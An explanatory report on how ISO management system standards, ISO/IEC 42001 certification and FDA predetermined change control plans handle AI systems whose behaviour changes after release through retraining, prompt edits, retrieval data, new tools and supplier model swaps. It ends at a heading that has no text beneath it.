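# Management system standards and AI systems that keep changing after release

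## What management system standards control, and how AI systems change

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, including how it assigns responsibility, plans its work, checks the results and corrects mistakes. The best known is ISO 9001, the quality management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Others cover environmental protection, workplace safety, information security and, in ISO/IEC 42001, artificial intelligence. An organisation that meets such a standard can have an outside auditor confirm it, and many buyers ask their suppliers for the resulting certificate.

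Management system standards were developed for factories and services in which a product changes when somebody decides to change it. An AI system's behaviour can change from one day to the next because a clerk updated a document, a supplier replaced the model, or users began asking about something new. Lawmakers, standards committees and companies have proposed different ways to control such a product.

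A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. One for electric kettles might limit how hot the handle gets, which a laboratory can measure. ISO 9001 requires the manufacturer to find out which limits apply, design to them, check that the kettles it produces stay within them, and deal with any that do not, but it sets no product limits of its own. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the current edition, calls its requirements "complementary to requirements for products and services". Certification to ISO 9001 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a kettle to pass the product test. Legal approval is a separate process in which the manufacturer or an outside body establishes that a particular design meets the requirements of a product law and may go on sale.

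### Plan, do, check, act

ISO's *Quality management systems* (2015), the previous edition of ISO 9001, describes the four-step control cycle that management system standards share: plan, do, check and act. In the planning step, an organization sets objectives, provides the resources to reach them, and identifies risks and opportunities. It then carries out the plan. In the checking step, it monitors and, where applicable, measures its processes and their products against the objectives and requirements, and reports the results. Finally, it acts to improve performance where necessary, and planning starts again.

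Suppose a plant fills half-litre bottles of water. Its engineers want almost no bottles below 500 millilitres, and individual fills vary with a standard deviation of about 1 millilitre, so they plan for an average of 503. Once the line is running, an operator measures four bottles every half-hour and plots their average on a chart. One afternoon the average is 501.2. All four bottles hold more than half a litre, but the average is too low to attribute to chance, so a mechanic opens the machine, finds a worn valve and replaces it. The engineers then shorten the interval between valve inspections.

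Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, gave "too low to put down to chance" an exact meaning. Every process varies, even one in perfect order, so he wanted a way to tell whether today's variation is the usual kind. His control chart sets two limits around the long-run average μ, at μ ± 3σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of single items and n is the number of items in each sample. For the bottles, the limits are 503 ± 3 × 1/√4, or 501.5 and 504.5. If the process is stable and its variation follows the normal curve, a sample average falls outside the limits about once in 370 samples. A plant that samples every half-hour round the clock can expect one false alarm in roughly eight days, which is an acceptable rate. While the averages stay inside the limits and show no trend, the operator should leave the machine alone, because adjusting it in response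 to ordinary variation makes the output vary more.

Shewhart later drew specification, production and inspection as a circle instead of a straight line. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, taught these methods in Japan after the Second World War, and the four-step version goes back to S. Mizuno of the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 1959. Deming came to prefer "study" to "check" as the name for the third step. The original chart needs a quantity to plot and a period of stable operation from which to work out what is normal, requirements that are easy to forget when the cycle is presented only as a diagram.

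### ISO 9001 and the spread of the cycle

ISO 9001 adopted the cycle but did not make the statistics compulsory. Each organisation decides what to monitor and how to measure it. This freedom let a standard with roots in manufacturing apply to "any organization, regardless of its type or size", in the words of the 2015 edition. The first edition came out in 1987, according to 9001Simplified's *What Is ISO 9001?*, and *ISO 9001:2026*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), reports that more than a million organisations in 189 countries use the standard. Under the rules in ISO (2021), management system standards share their clause numbers, clause titles, core definitions and common text, so a quality manager who opens the AI standard finds planning in clause 6 and improvement in clause 10, as in ISO 9001.

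ISO (2026) announced a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, the first full revision in a decade according to ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026). The foreword to the final draft lists stronger management of change among the main revisions, and *ISO 9001 publication date confirmed*, a preview by the certification company LRQA, mentions planning, communicating, monitoring and reviewing changes. These stronger requirements concern changes to the quality management system, such as a new approval procedure, and add no new rules for changes to a product. Existing certificates do not lapse at once, because Global ACI, an international body for accreditation, has set a three-year transition. From 31 March 2028, certifiers may issue new certificates only to the 2026 edition.

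### Baselines, audits and approval

At the bottling plant, the valve type, machine settings, 503-millilitre target and chart limits together form a baseline, the recorded state against which people judge later changes. To install a faster valve, the plant uses change control. Someone proposes the valve, someone works out what it could affect, a person with authority approves it, the engineers test it, and the plant records each step. The engineers then compute new chart limits, because the old ones were based on the old valve.

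ISO (2019), a paper on change in the 2015 edition, explains the clauses that make this habit a requirement. An organisation must plan changes to its management system. In daily operation it must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and act against any adverse effects. It must review and control changes to a design, and changes to production or service "to the extent necessary" to keep meeting requirements. That phrase leaves much to judgement. ISO accepts that some changes need careful management while others need no formal action, and suggests that organisations rank them by the likelihood and severity of their consequences and by their effect on customers. A firm can change what it sells every day and keep its certificate, provided it knows that it is making a change and has considered the possible consequences.

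In the standards, a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. A glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes a correction, which removes the nonconformity, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. If a bottle is underfilled, topping it up is a correction, and inspecting the valves more often is a corrective action. The glossary of the certification body NQA lists preventing recurrence as one purpose of corrective action.

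In a certification audit, an outside body looks for evidence that an organisation meets a standard's requirements. ISO describes certification as voluntary and leaves it to independent certification bodies. Firms also audit themselves and their suppliers, but the certificate comes from the independent body. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that certification must be based on a standard that contains requirements and not just guidance, and it lists the AI management system standard among those with requirements. Certificates commonly last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year in between. The auditor interviews staff and reads a sample of records, but does not test the product.

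In product law, conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Either the provider or an outside body carries it out, depending on the product. EU product laws tend to state their requirements broadly and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. An ISO 9001 certificate does not by itself give a company that presumption under the EU AI Act.

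Mass production relies on both product approval and process control. An approval body examines one kettle, or a few, and the factory then makes a million. A well-controlled production process gives the authorities reason to believe that the millionth kettle is like the first. Copies of a program are identical, so with software the concern is instead that the design they share will change. When a product runs on its supplier's servers, that design can change for every customer at once.

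### How an AI system changes after release

An energy company might run an AI assistant on its website. When a customer asks about a refund, the company's software combines several parts into one input: standing instructions on tone and what to refuse (the system prompt), passages about refunds found by searching the company's documents, descriptions of tools such as an account look-up, and the customer's question. The software sends this input to a general-purpose AI model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how likely each possible next word is, and settings control how freely the software picks among the likely ones. If the output is a request to use a tool, the company's software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model for another round.

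Each of these parts can change while the rest stay as they were.

| Route | What changes physically | Who can do it | How fast | Does a version number change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | The numbers in the weight file, or a small add-on file of extra weights | Whoever holds the weights; also customers, where the supplier sells fine-tuning | Hours for a small fine-tune, weeks or months for a large retraining | Usually |
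| Edited instructions and settings | A text file or a configuration entry | Developers, product managers, anyone with access to the settings page | Seconds to minutes | Not the model's; the prompt has a number only if the company keeps one |
| Changed reference data (retrieval) | The documents and their search index | Anyone who can edit the documents, including strangers if the system searches the web | Minutes, often continuously | Rarely |
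| New tools and permissions | The tool list, the access keys, or the code behind a tool | Developers, administrators, tool suppliers, sometimes users who connect an account | Minutes | Not the model's |
| Supplier's replacement of the model | Which weight file answers the request | The supplier | At once for the customer, with or without notice | At the supplier, yes; the customer's own product may keep its number |
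| Changed environment around an unchanged system | Nothing in the system | Nobody in particular | Overnight or over years | No |

Version numbers are of limited help, even in the rows where they change. Fine-tuning often leaves the original weight file untouched and adds a small file of adjustments beside it, so the base model's name stays the same although the behaviour changes. Suppliers of hosted models commonly offer a general name that points to the newest version and a dated name that points to a fixed version. A company that uses the dated name stays on that version until the supplier retires it, and then has to move on the supplier's timetable. The supplier can also change the filters around a model, or the software that runs it, without changing the name.

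Because of how retrieval works, a small edit to one document can change answers that relied on another. The software splits each document into passages and computes a list of numbers to represent each passage's content. It does the same for the customer's question, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If somebody adds a leaflet about refunds for solar panels, its passages may outrank the one that used to answer questions about ordinary refunds, so the model no longer receives the old passage even though nobody changed it.

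The assistant's environment can also change. A jump in energy prices may bring many questions about hardship payments that its testers never tried, or a new law may make a correct answer about refunds wrong. People call this kind of change "drift" when it is gradual, whether it happens in the system or its surroundings.

### Which routes strain the assumption

Change control depends on people being able to identify, assess and record a change. The test for each route of change is therefore whether the system's behaviour can shift without people completing all three steps.

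It is easy to identify that a model has been retrained, but hard to assess what the retraining changed. An engineer starts the training job, and a checksum proves that the new file differs from the old one. When a bottling plant fits a new valve, an engineer can reason that the fill volume may shift and that the glue on the labels will not be affected. Nobody can reliably tell from a set of fine-tuning examples, or from the altered weights, which of a model's many abilities and habits will change, so testers have to check broadly and may still miss what changed.

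A company can easily keep every version of its prompt, but editing the prompt doesn't feel like changing the product. The person who edits it may work in marketing and think of the job as rewording, yet even a short edit can have a large effect because it goes into every later conversation. Changes are even harder to recognize when the system retrieves documents, since an employee who corrects a leaflet doesn't think of that as changing an AI system. If the system searches the open web, the company cannot register the edits at all, though it can log which passages went into each answer and so reconstruct later what the model was given.

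A company will usually notice when it adds a new tool, but it can more easily miss a change when a tool's supplier rewrites the code and keeps the name. New tools also make older test results less useful, because those results may come from a system that could only answer questions, while the current one can issue refunds.

Organisations already deal with suppliers replacing what they provide, and ISO's paper on change gives changes related to external providers as an example of what an organisation should plan for. A bottling plant can test a new valve on a bench before fitting it, but the customer of a hosted model often cannot inspect the weights. If the customer's software calls the model by its general name, the customer may learn of the change from its own users' complaints.

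The changed environment fits the assumption worst, because there is no event to log. Only measurement can reveal it, and some AI systems have the two things Shewhart's chart needs. A bank can plot a fraud detector's rate of false alarms week by week, with a delay while investigators settle the cases. A general assistant has no equivalent of fill volume. ISO's *Quality management*, the vocabulary that accompanies ISO 9001, uses the term "special process" in its 2026 final draft for a process whose results cannot be readily or economically validated. Welding is the usual example, since the sure way to test a weld is to break it. Manufacturers therefore qualify the process instead of the product. They fix the materials, the temperature and the welder's training, show that this combination gives sound welds, and qualify again when any of it changes. This remedy is hard to apply to an AI assistant,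 because the things one would want to fix are the ones in the table above that keep changing.

Someone therefore has to decide which changes need a full assessment and which need only a log entry. ISO leaves that decision to the organisation, while the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The decision matters more when changes are frequent. A company that edits its prompt ten times a week makes about 500 changes between yearly audits. The auditor samples the change log and checks that each sampled entry has an assessment and an approval. This check misses edits that were never logged because nobody thought of them as changes.

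## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation around the system

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 to apply the control cycle to artificial intelligence. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt the standard, including one that, like the energy company, puts somebody else's model on its website. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is identical to the international text and has 52 pages, about half of them guidance. Its introduction says that systems that keep learning, and so change their behaviour during use, "require special consideration".

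ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An AI system is the software itself. Some of the standard's rules on change apply to the procedures and others to the software, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

### The clauses on change

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
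| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.3 Planning of changes | Make changes to the management system "in a planned manner" | How much planning is enough |
| 8.1 Operational control | Control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, act against harm, and control what suppliers provide | The criteria and the method of control |
| 8.2 Risk assessment | Repeat it at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur" | The interval, and what is significant |
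| 8.4 Impact assessment | Repeat it at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed to occur" | The interval, and what is significant |
| 9.1 Monitoring | Determine what to measure, how and when, and keep the results | The measures and their limits |
| 9.2 Internal audit | Check the management system against the standard and against its own rules | The frequency and the methods |
| 9.3 Management review | Have top management look at trends in faults, measurements and audit results | The interval |
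| 10.2 Corrective action | Correct a nonconformity, deal with its consequences, look for the cause, and check that any remedy worked | The size of the remedy |

Clause 6.3 covers changes such as a new approval form or a new safety committee, rather than changes to the AI system itself. If the energy company replaces the model behind its assistant, the relevant clause is 8.1, whose wording is close to that of ISO 9001.

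A risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be for the organisation, individuals and society, then compares the result with limits the organisation has set. An impact assessment covers what the system's use, or foreseeable misuse, could do to people, leaving aside the organisation's own interests. Their triggers also differ by a word. If the supplier replaces the assistant's model overnight without notice, a significant change has occurred, so clause 8.2 calls for a new risk assessment. But nobody at the energy company proposed the change, so on a literal reading clause 8.4 does not call for a new impact assessment until the next planned one. This may be an accident of drafting. A careful company would redo both, since the standard requires it to consider the impact results when it assesses risk.

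Clause 10.2 applies only to nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement, and the company often writes the requirement for an assistant's answers itself. If it tolerates errors in 5 per cent of answers about refunds, a single wrong answer is not a nonconformity. The customer may get an apology, but the standard does not require anyone to look for the cause until the error rate exceeds 5 per cent.

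### No definition of a significant change

Much depends on the word "significant", but it is not among the standard's 26 defined terms. For general AI vocabulary, the standard refers readers to ISO/IEC 22989. It also has no test for when a changed system has become a new one. The closest provision is a control under which the organisation must document requirements for "new AI systems or material enhancements to existing systems". The duty is the same in both cases, so a company can comply without deciding whether its system is new or enhanced.

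The guidance on impact assessments suggests that an organisation consider a new assessment when there are significant changes to how critical the system's purpose and context are, to the complexity of the technology and the level of automation, or to the sensitivity of the data. This helps a company identify which kinds of change matter, but the guidance doesn't define how large a change has to be to count as significant.

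Giving the energy company's assistant a tool that pays out refunds raises the level of automation, and connecting it to customers' payment histories makes the data more sensitive, so both changes match triggers for a new assessment. It is less clear whether replacing the model does, because the new model may be no more complex than the old one and still answer differently. A marketing employee's edit to the system prompt matches none of the triggers, even if it leads the assistant to promise refunds that the company does not owe. The list is better at catching changes in a system's purpose than changes in its behaviour.

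Each organisation therefore has to write its own threshold for a significant change. One company may count every model replacement while its competitor counts only a change of purpose, and both can hold certificates. This freedom allows a hospital and a games studio to use the same standard. The standard does require written risk criteria and an assessment process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results", and an auditor could object to a threshold that undermines either. But it sets no figure for the auditor to compare with the company's own, and the company has a reason to set its threshold high because every significant change requires an assessment.

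### Controls on testing, release and operation

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risk. An organisation compares its own measures with the list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or leaving out each control. A certified organisation may therefore have left out some of the 38. Annex B gives guidance on each control, and organisations don't have to justify departing from it.

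The control on verification and validation requires an organisation to define its tests and the criteria for using them. The guidance suggests acceptable error rates and test data that represent the intended use. Under the deployment control, the organisation must write a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", such as test results and management sign-offs. The guidance adds that a company can deploy the software and the model separately, which matters when an unchanged application starts to call a different model. If a system misses its criteria, the organisation can improve it or reconsider the intended use or the performance requirements, so the system is not automatically barred from release.

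Once a system is running, the control on operation calls at least for monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The guidance here deals with drift directly. It explains that a system's performance can change even when the system has stopped learning, usually because the incoming data have changed, and that monitoring can show when to retrain. As an example of a measure it names the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error:

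F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For a bank's fraud detector, TP is the number of frauds caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of frauds missed. Suppose that in a week with 100 frauds, the detector catches 80, misses 20 and raises 20 false alarms. Its score is 160/200, or 0.80. Some months later, after fraudsters have changed their methods, it catches 60 out of 100 with the same 20 false alarms, and scores 120/180, or 0.67. If the bank has set a minimum of 0.75, the fall should lead to retraining. If the minimum is 0.65, the fall does not trigger retraining, and the bank can still conform to the standard. The formula also gives a missed fraud the same weight as a false alarm, so under the guidance the organisation should weigh the impact of each before choosing the measure.

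Two further controls matter when something goes wrong. Organisations must keep event logs at least while the system is in use, and the guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. The supplier control requires a process to ensure that the organisation's use of bought-in components fits its own approach to responsible AI. Under the guidance, the organisation should require the supplier to take corrective action if a component performs badly, but a small customer of a large model developer may find this hard to enforce. The control does not require the customer to obtain advance notice of a new model. To manage the change itself, a company can stay on a dated version and test the replacement before switching.

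### What a certifier examines

Certifiers of all management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those certifying AI management systems (ISO, 2025). An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, as well as 24 hours of training and some supervised audits. The audit team, as a group, must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier may not advise its client on AI management or carry out the client's internal audits. If a client withholds confidential material such as source code, the certifier must decide whether it can do the audit without that material, and must not proceed if it cannot.

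Experienced auditors were scarce when the rules came out. An audit team leader should already have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security management audits count instead. The earliest certificates are older than the rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024, and the AI developer Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

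*Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued by the certifier A-LIGN to the software company Automation Anywhere, shows what a buyer sees. It covers all the company's AI-based automation products, including the company's own models and third-party language models accessed through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 and cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability. It gives no version number for any model, so Automation Anywhere could replace every model in its products without making the certificate out of date. According to the small print, the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the products are certified.

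That disclaimer follows from the rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist India's accreditation body uses to review certifiers, also includes the general rule that a certification mark may not appear on a product or its packaging.

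Certificates vary widely in scope. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that the "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, describe a certificate for the management system behind one family of language models, IBM's Granite. Second-hand lists of certificate holders can mislead. The Center for European Policy Analysis counts OpenAI among the holders, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists three audit programmes for its enterprise products, none of them ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may hold a certificate that the page leaves out. A buyer to whom certification matters should ask for the certificate and read its scope.

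Auditors work from samples, as the Italian accreditation body Accredia (2011) notes in its training slides. Suppose the company from the previous section, which edits its prompt 500 times between yearly audits, released ten of those edits without approval. An auditor who checks 25 edits at random has about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. If half the edits had lacked approval, the auditor would almost certainly notice. Sampling is therefore good at finding habitual failures but poor at finding a rare bad change, and with AI systems one bad change can reach every user.

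### Seven models between two audits

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) quotes the rule for surveillance audits, which requires at least one per calendar year and the first within 12 months of the certification decision. Taken alone, the rule would let a certifier hold one surveillance audit in January and the next in December of the following year, 23 months later. European Accreditation's *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* deals with a similar case, in which a renewal audit is delayed from December to January and a whole calendar year passes without any audit.

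In practice the gap is often close to a year. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS passed the audit with no findings in November 2025, twelve months after announcing its certificate.

Model developers release much more often than that. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by the certifier Schellman, on 13 January 2025, so its first surveillance audit fell due by 13 January 2026 at the latest. Between those dates the company released seven models on six days:

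| Date in 2025 | Release |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 15 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The announcement does not give audit dates, so this count uses the longest gap that the rule allows. An earlier audit would not change the count much. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates its entry for the certificate to 21 October 2025. That date may not match an audit date, but six of the seven models were already out by then. The table also leaves out changes that came without a new model name. On 7 May, for instance, Anthropic added web search to the interface businesses use to access its models, which let text from outside pages into the input.

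### The dispute over procedures and behaviour

Critics object that a certificate attests to procedures, while customers and the public care about what the system does. In CEPA's article, the researcher Anda Bologa calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" but notes that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias. A second objection, based on the Anthropic dates, is that the models in use at one audit may have been replaced several times before the auditor returns.

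Defenders answer that the standard was not designed to approve products. The AIQI Consortium contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the EU AI Act's focus on individual systems. ISO/IEC 42006 refers to a separate standard for bodies that certify products, and allows a management system certificate to serve as one piece of evidence in product certification. As for speed, the yearly audit is the least frequent of several checks. The organisation is supposed to test before each deployment and monitor the system while it runs, and the auditor looks at whether it does. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that rigid laws struggle to keep pace with the technology, whereas standards gave his company a structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy.

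This reply largely answers the complaint about intervals. If auditors came every week, they would still be reading change logs and interviewing staff, and they would know little more about how the latest model behaves. The complaint about behaviour is harder to answer. The defence relies on the organisation's own fast checks being good, but the standard sets no minimum for them. The company chooses the measures, the pass marks and the meaning of "significant". A certified company can follow its release procedure exactly and still release a harmful update if its tests look for the wrong thing. Some well-known chatbot updates did get past their developers' checks. AWS's clean audit is good evidence that the company follows its procedures, but a customer who wants to know whether a model on AWS has become less accurate since last year has to ask for test results.

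The public argument about certification lacks evidence on whether it helps. Neither CEPA's article nor the announcements from Anthropic and AWS cite a study of certified organisations. A useful study could follow the same companies before and after certification, and record how many faulty updates reached users and how long each took to fix. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would not be enough, because careful companies are probably more likely to apply.

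### Drift and the European edition

A technical standard for measuring drift could supply some of the missing minimum requirements. The AIQI Consortium's FAQ states that no widely adopted standard fully addresses consistent performance or drift when a company retrains a model or changes the underlying technology, and calls this "an open challenge". In the meantime, it recommends documentation and continuous monitoring, and points to existing standards for measuring performance and planned ones on topics such as detecting hallucinations (statements that a model makes up).

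An overall score can stay the same even when many individual answers change. Suppose the old version of an assistant and its replacement each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The replacement may fail on the same 100 questions, or it may have fixed all of those and got 100 others wrong. In the second case, the outcome has changed for a fifth of the questions, but the score is still 90 per cent. Customers who relied on the answers that used to be right will notice. A standard for consistency would have to require a question-by-question comparison and set a limit on newly wrong answers. The acceptable number depends heavily on the use, which may be part of why no general standard exists.

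On 13 March 2026, CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the ISO (2023) text as a European standard without modification. National standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 and withdraw conflicting standards. European status does not by itself bring a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. CEPA reports that a separate European standard, EN 18286, is meant to support that presumption for providers of high-risk systems. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

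## How medical device and vehicle regulators handle software that changes

Regulators of medical devices and vehicles can't let manufacturers set all their own acceptance criteria, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, because a bad update to a ventilator or a steering system can kill someone. They also can't repeat a full approval for every update without delaying fixes and improvements. They faced this problem before lawmakers wrote general rules for AI, and they handled it in different ways.

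### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before they go on sale. Through the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which involves a fuller review of the evidence. Under all three routes, the manufacturer must generally return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

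A manufacturer could retrain an image classifier every month, and reviewing each update separately would be slow. In 2019 the FDA proposed reviewing planned changes together with the original device. Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). A change needs no new application if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The device has to be safe and effective "without any change", so a manufacturer can't get a weak product onto the market by promising to retrain it later.

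The statute also requires a company that wants to show equivalence to a device with a plan to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a version changed under the plan. Otherwise, a series of updates that the FDA had never examined could gradually change the standard for other companies.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It is not binding, and it keeps the three-part plan set out in the December 2024 edition of the same guidance:

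- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. It states how often updates will come, whether software or a person applies them, and whether they go to every device or only to particular hospitals. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it, release it and monitor it afterwards. It includes the acceptance limits. Test data must stay separate from the data used to build the model, and should generally come from different sites.
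- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of making them all.

The manufacturer carries out the plan within its quality management system. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the management system standard for medical devices. If a company applies for premarket approval and its manufacturing controls do not meet the quality rules, the FDA must refuse the plan. The American approach therefore relies on a management system but adds product limits that the FDA has seen.

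### A worked example: new X-ray machines

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model and make it work with more X-ray machines. The FDA uses letters in place of performance figures, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the original version catches 92 per cent of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90 per cent of well-placed ones (its specificity). The plan covers any X-ray machine whose images reach a stated resolution. For each new machine, the manufacturer must collect 1,000 test images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these, 400 show a misplaced tube and 600 a well-placed one, according to the majority view of three radiologists. The plan sets the acceptance limits at 87 per cent for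 sensitivity and 85 per cent for specificity, and applies them to the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval:

lower end = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of the n images that the model classified correctly. If the retrained model catches 368 of the 400 misplaced tubes, p is 92 per cent and the lower end is 89.3 per cent. If it also passes 546 of the 600 well-placed tubes, the lower end for specificity is 88.7 per cent. The model then meets both limits, so the manufacturer can release the update, revise the labelling, inform users and file the results without a new application to the FDA.

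Suppose the model catches only 356 misplaced tubes, or 89 per cent. That is above 87 per cent, but the lower end of the interval is 85.9 per cent, so the model misses the limit. It would have needed to catch 360. The protocol should require the manufacturer to record the failure and hold back the change. If an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted image files, the manufacturer may test again. Otherwise the software stays as it was, and hospitals can't use it with the new machine.

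The restriction on repeat tests matters because a weak model can pass by luck. A model with a true sensitivity of 87 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of catching 360 or more of the 400 tubes. If the manufacturer could try ten times with fresh images, the chance of at least one pass would rise to about a third.

The manufacturer also can't make the update acceptable by lowering the limit or changing who labels the images. In another FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer). The company needs a new submission even though the plan covered the change itself. Releasing an update that departs from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

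Retraining a model for a new X-ray machine can make the model worse at what it used to do well, so its earlier uses need testing too. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) tested models that detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and found that performance dropped at new hospitals. Retraining on data from those hospitals recovered the loss there, but performance fell significantly at the original hospital. The FDA asks manufacturers to check specifications that an update was not meant to change, and to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If each version only had to come within 5 percentage points of the one before, four updates could reduce sensitivity from 92 per cent to 72 per cent.

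### Changes that a plan cannot cover

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists "slight adaptations in the intended use" among the acceptable changes, but the FDA's guidance is stricter. The FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use, such as a different disease or patient group, to fall outside a plan, because their safety would be hard for it to judge in advance. It may allow some changes to the indications, such as naming an additional device that the software works with.

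The FDA's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use with smartphones whose cameras meet stated specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of clinicians |
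| Feeding tube software | Retraining to catch more misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting pneumothorax on the same images |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Retraining to improve sensitivity and specificity | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children |

A change in what the software does can require a new submission even if its accuracy stays the same. The pneumothorax detector is as accurate as the feeding tube detector, but it does a different job, whose risks nobody has assessed. In the intensive care example, the manufacturer retrains the model for one purpose and then notices that it can also do something else. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can add the new claim.

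The FDA will consider plans in which software retrains and updates itself without a person approving each version, and it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on such updates. A change too small to need a new submission doesn't belong in a plan, and the manufacturer only has to document it.

### How many devices have plans

Most AI devices do not have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024 and found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7 per cent. Of those 28, fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The share among all AI devices in use may well be lower, since many are older than the statute. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025,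 up from fewer than 100 in 2018.

One documented use of such a plan is an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update, which the manufacturer made under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer compared results for subgroups of patients with those of the earlier version. This procedure is close to the one in the worked example.

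The level of demand for plans is less clear. *Regulating AI Adaptation* analysed updates to FDA-authorised AI devices and found that manufacturers reported retraining on new data for fewer than 2 per cent of devices, and new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. The old rules may have discouraged retraining, in which case plans should make it more common, or manufacturers may have seen little reason to retrain. Plans cannot cover most new functions and claims, so they would not have spared manufacturers much paperwork for those changes.

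Outsiders can also find it hard to judge whether a device works equally well for different patients. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 included figures on race or ethnicity, and 73 included figures on sex. Even when a plan requires tests on subgroups, a hospital comparing an updated version with the original needs to know whom the manufacturer tested the first time.

### Arguments for and against approving changes in advance

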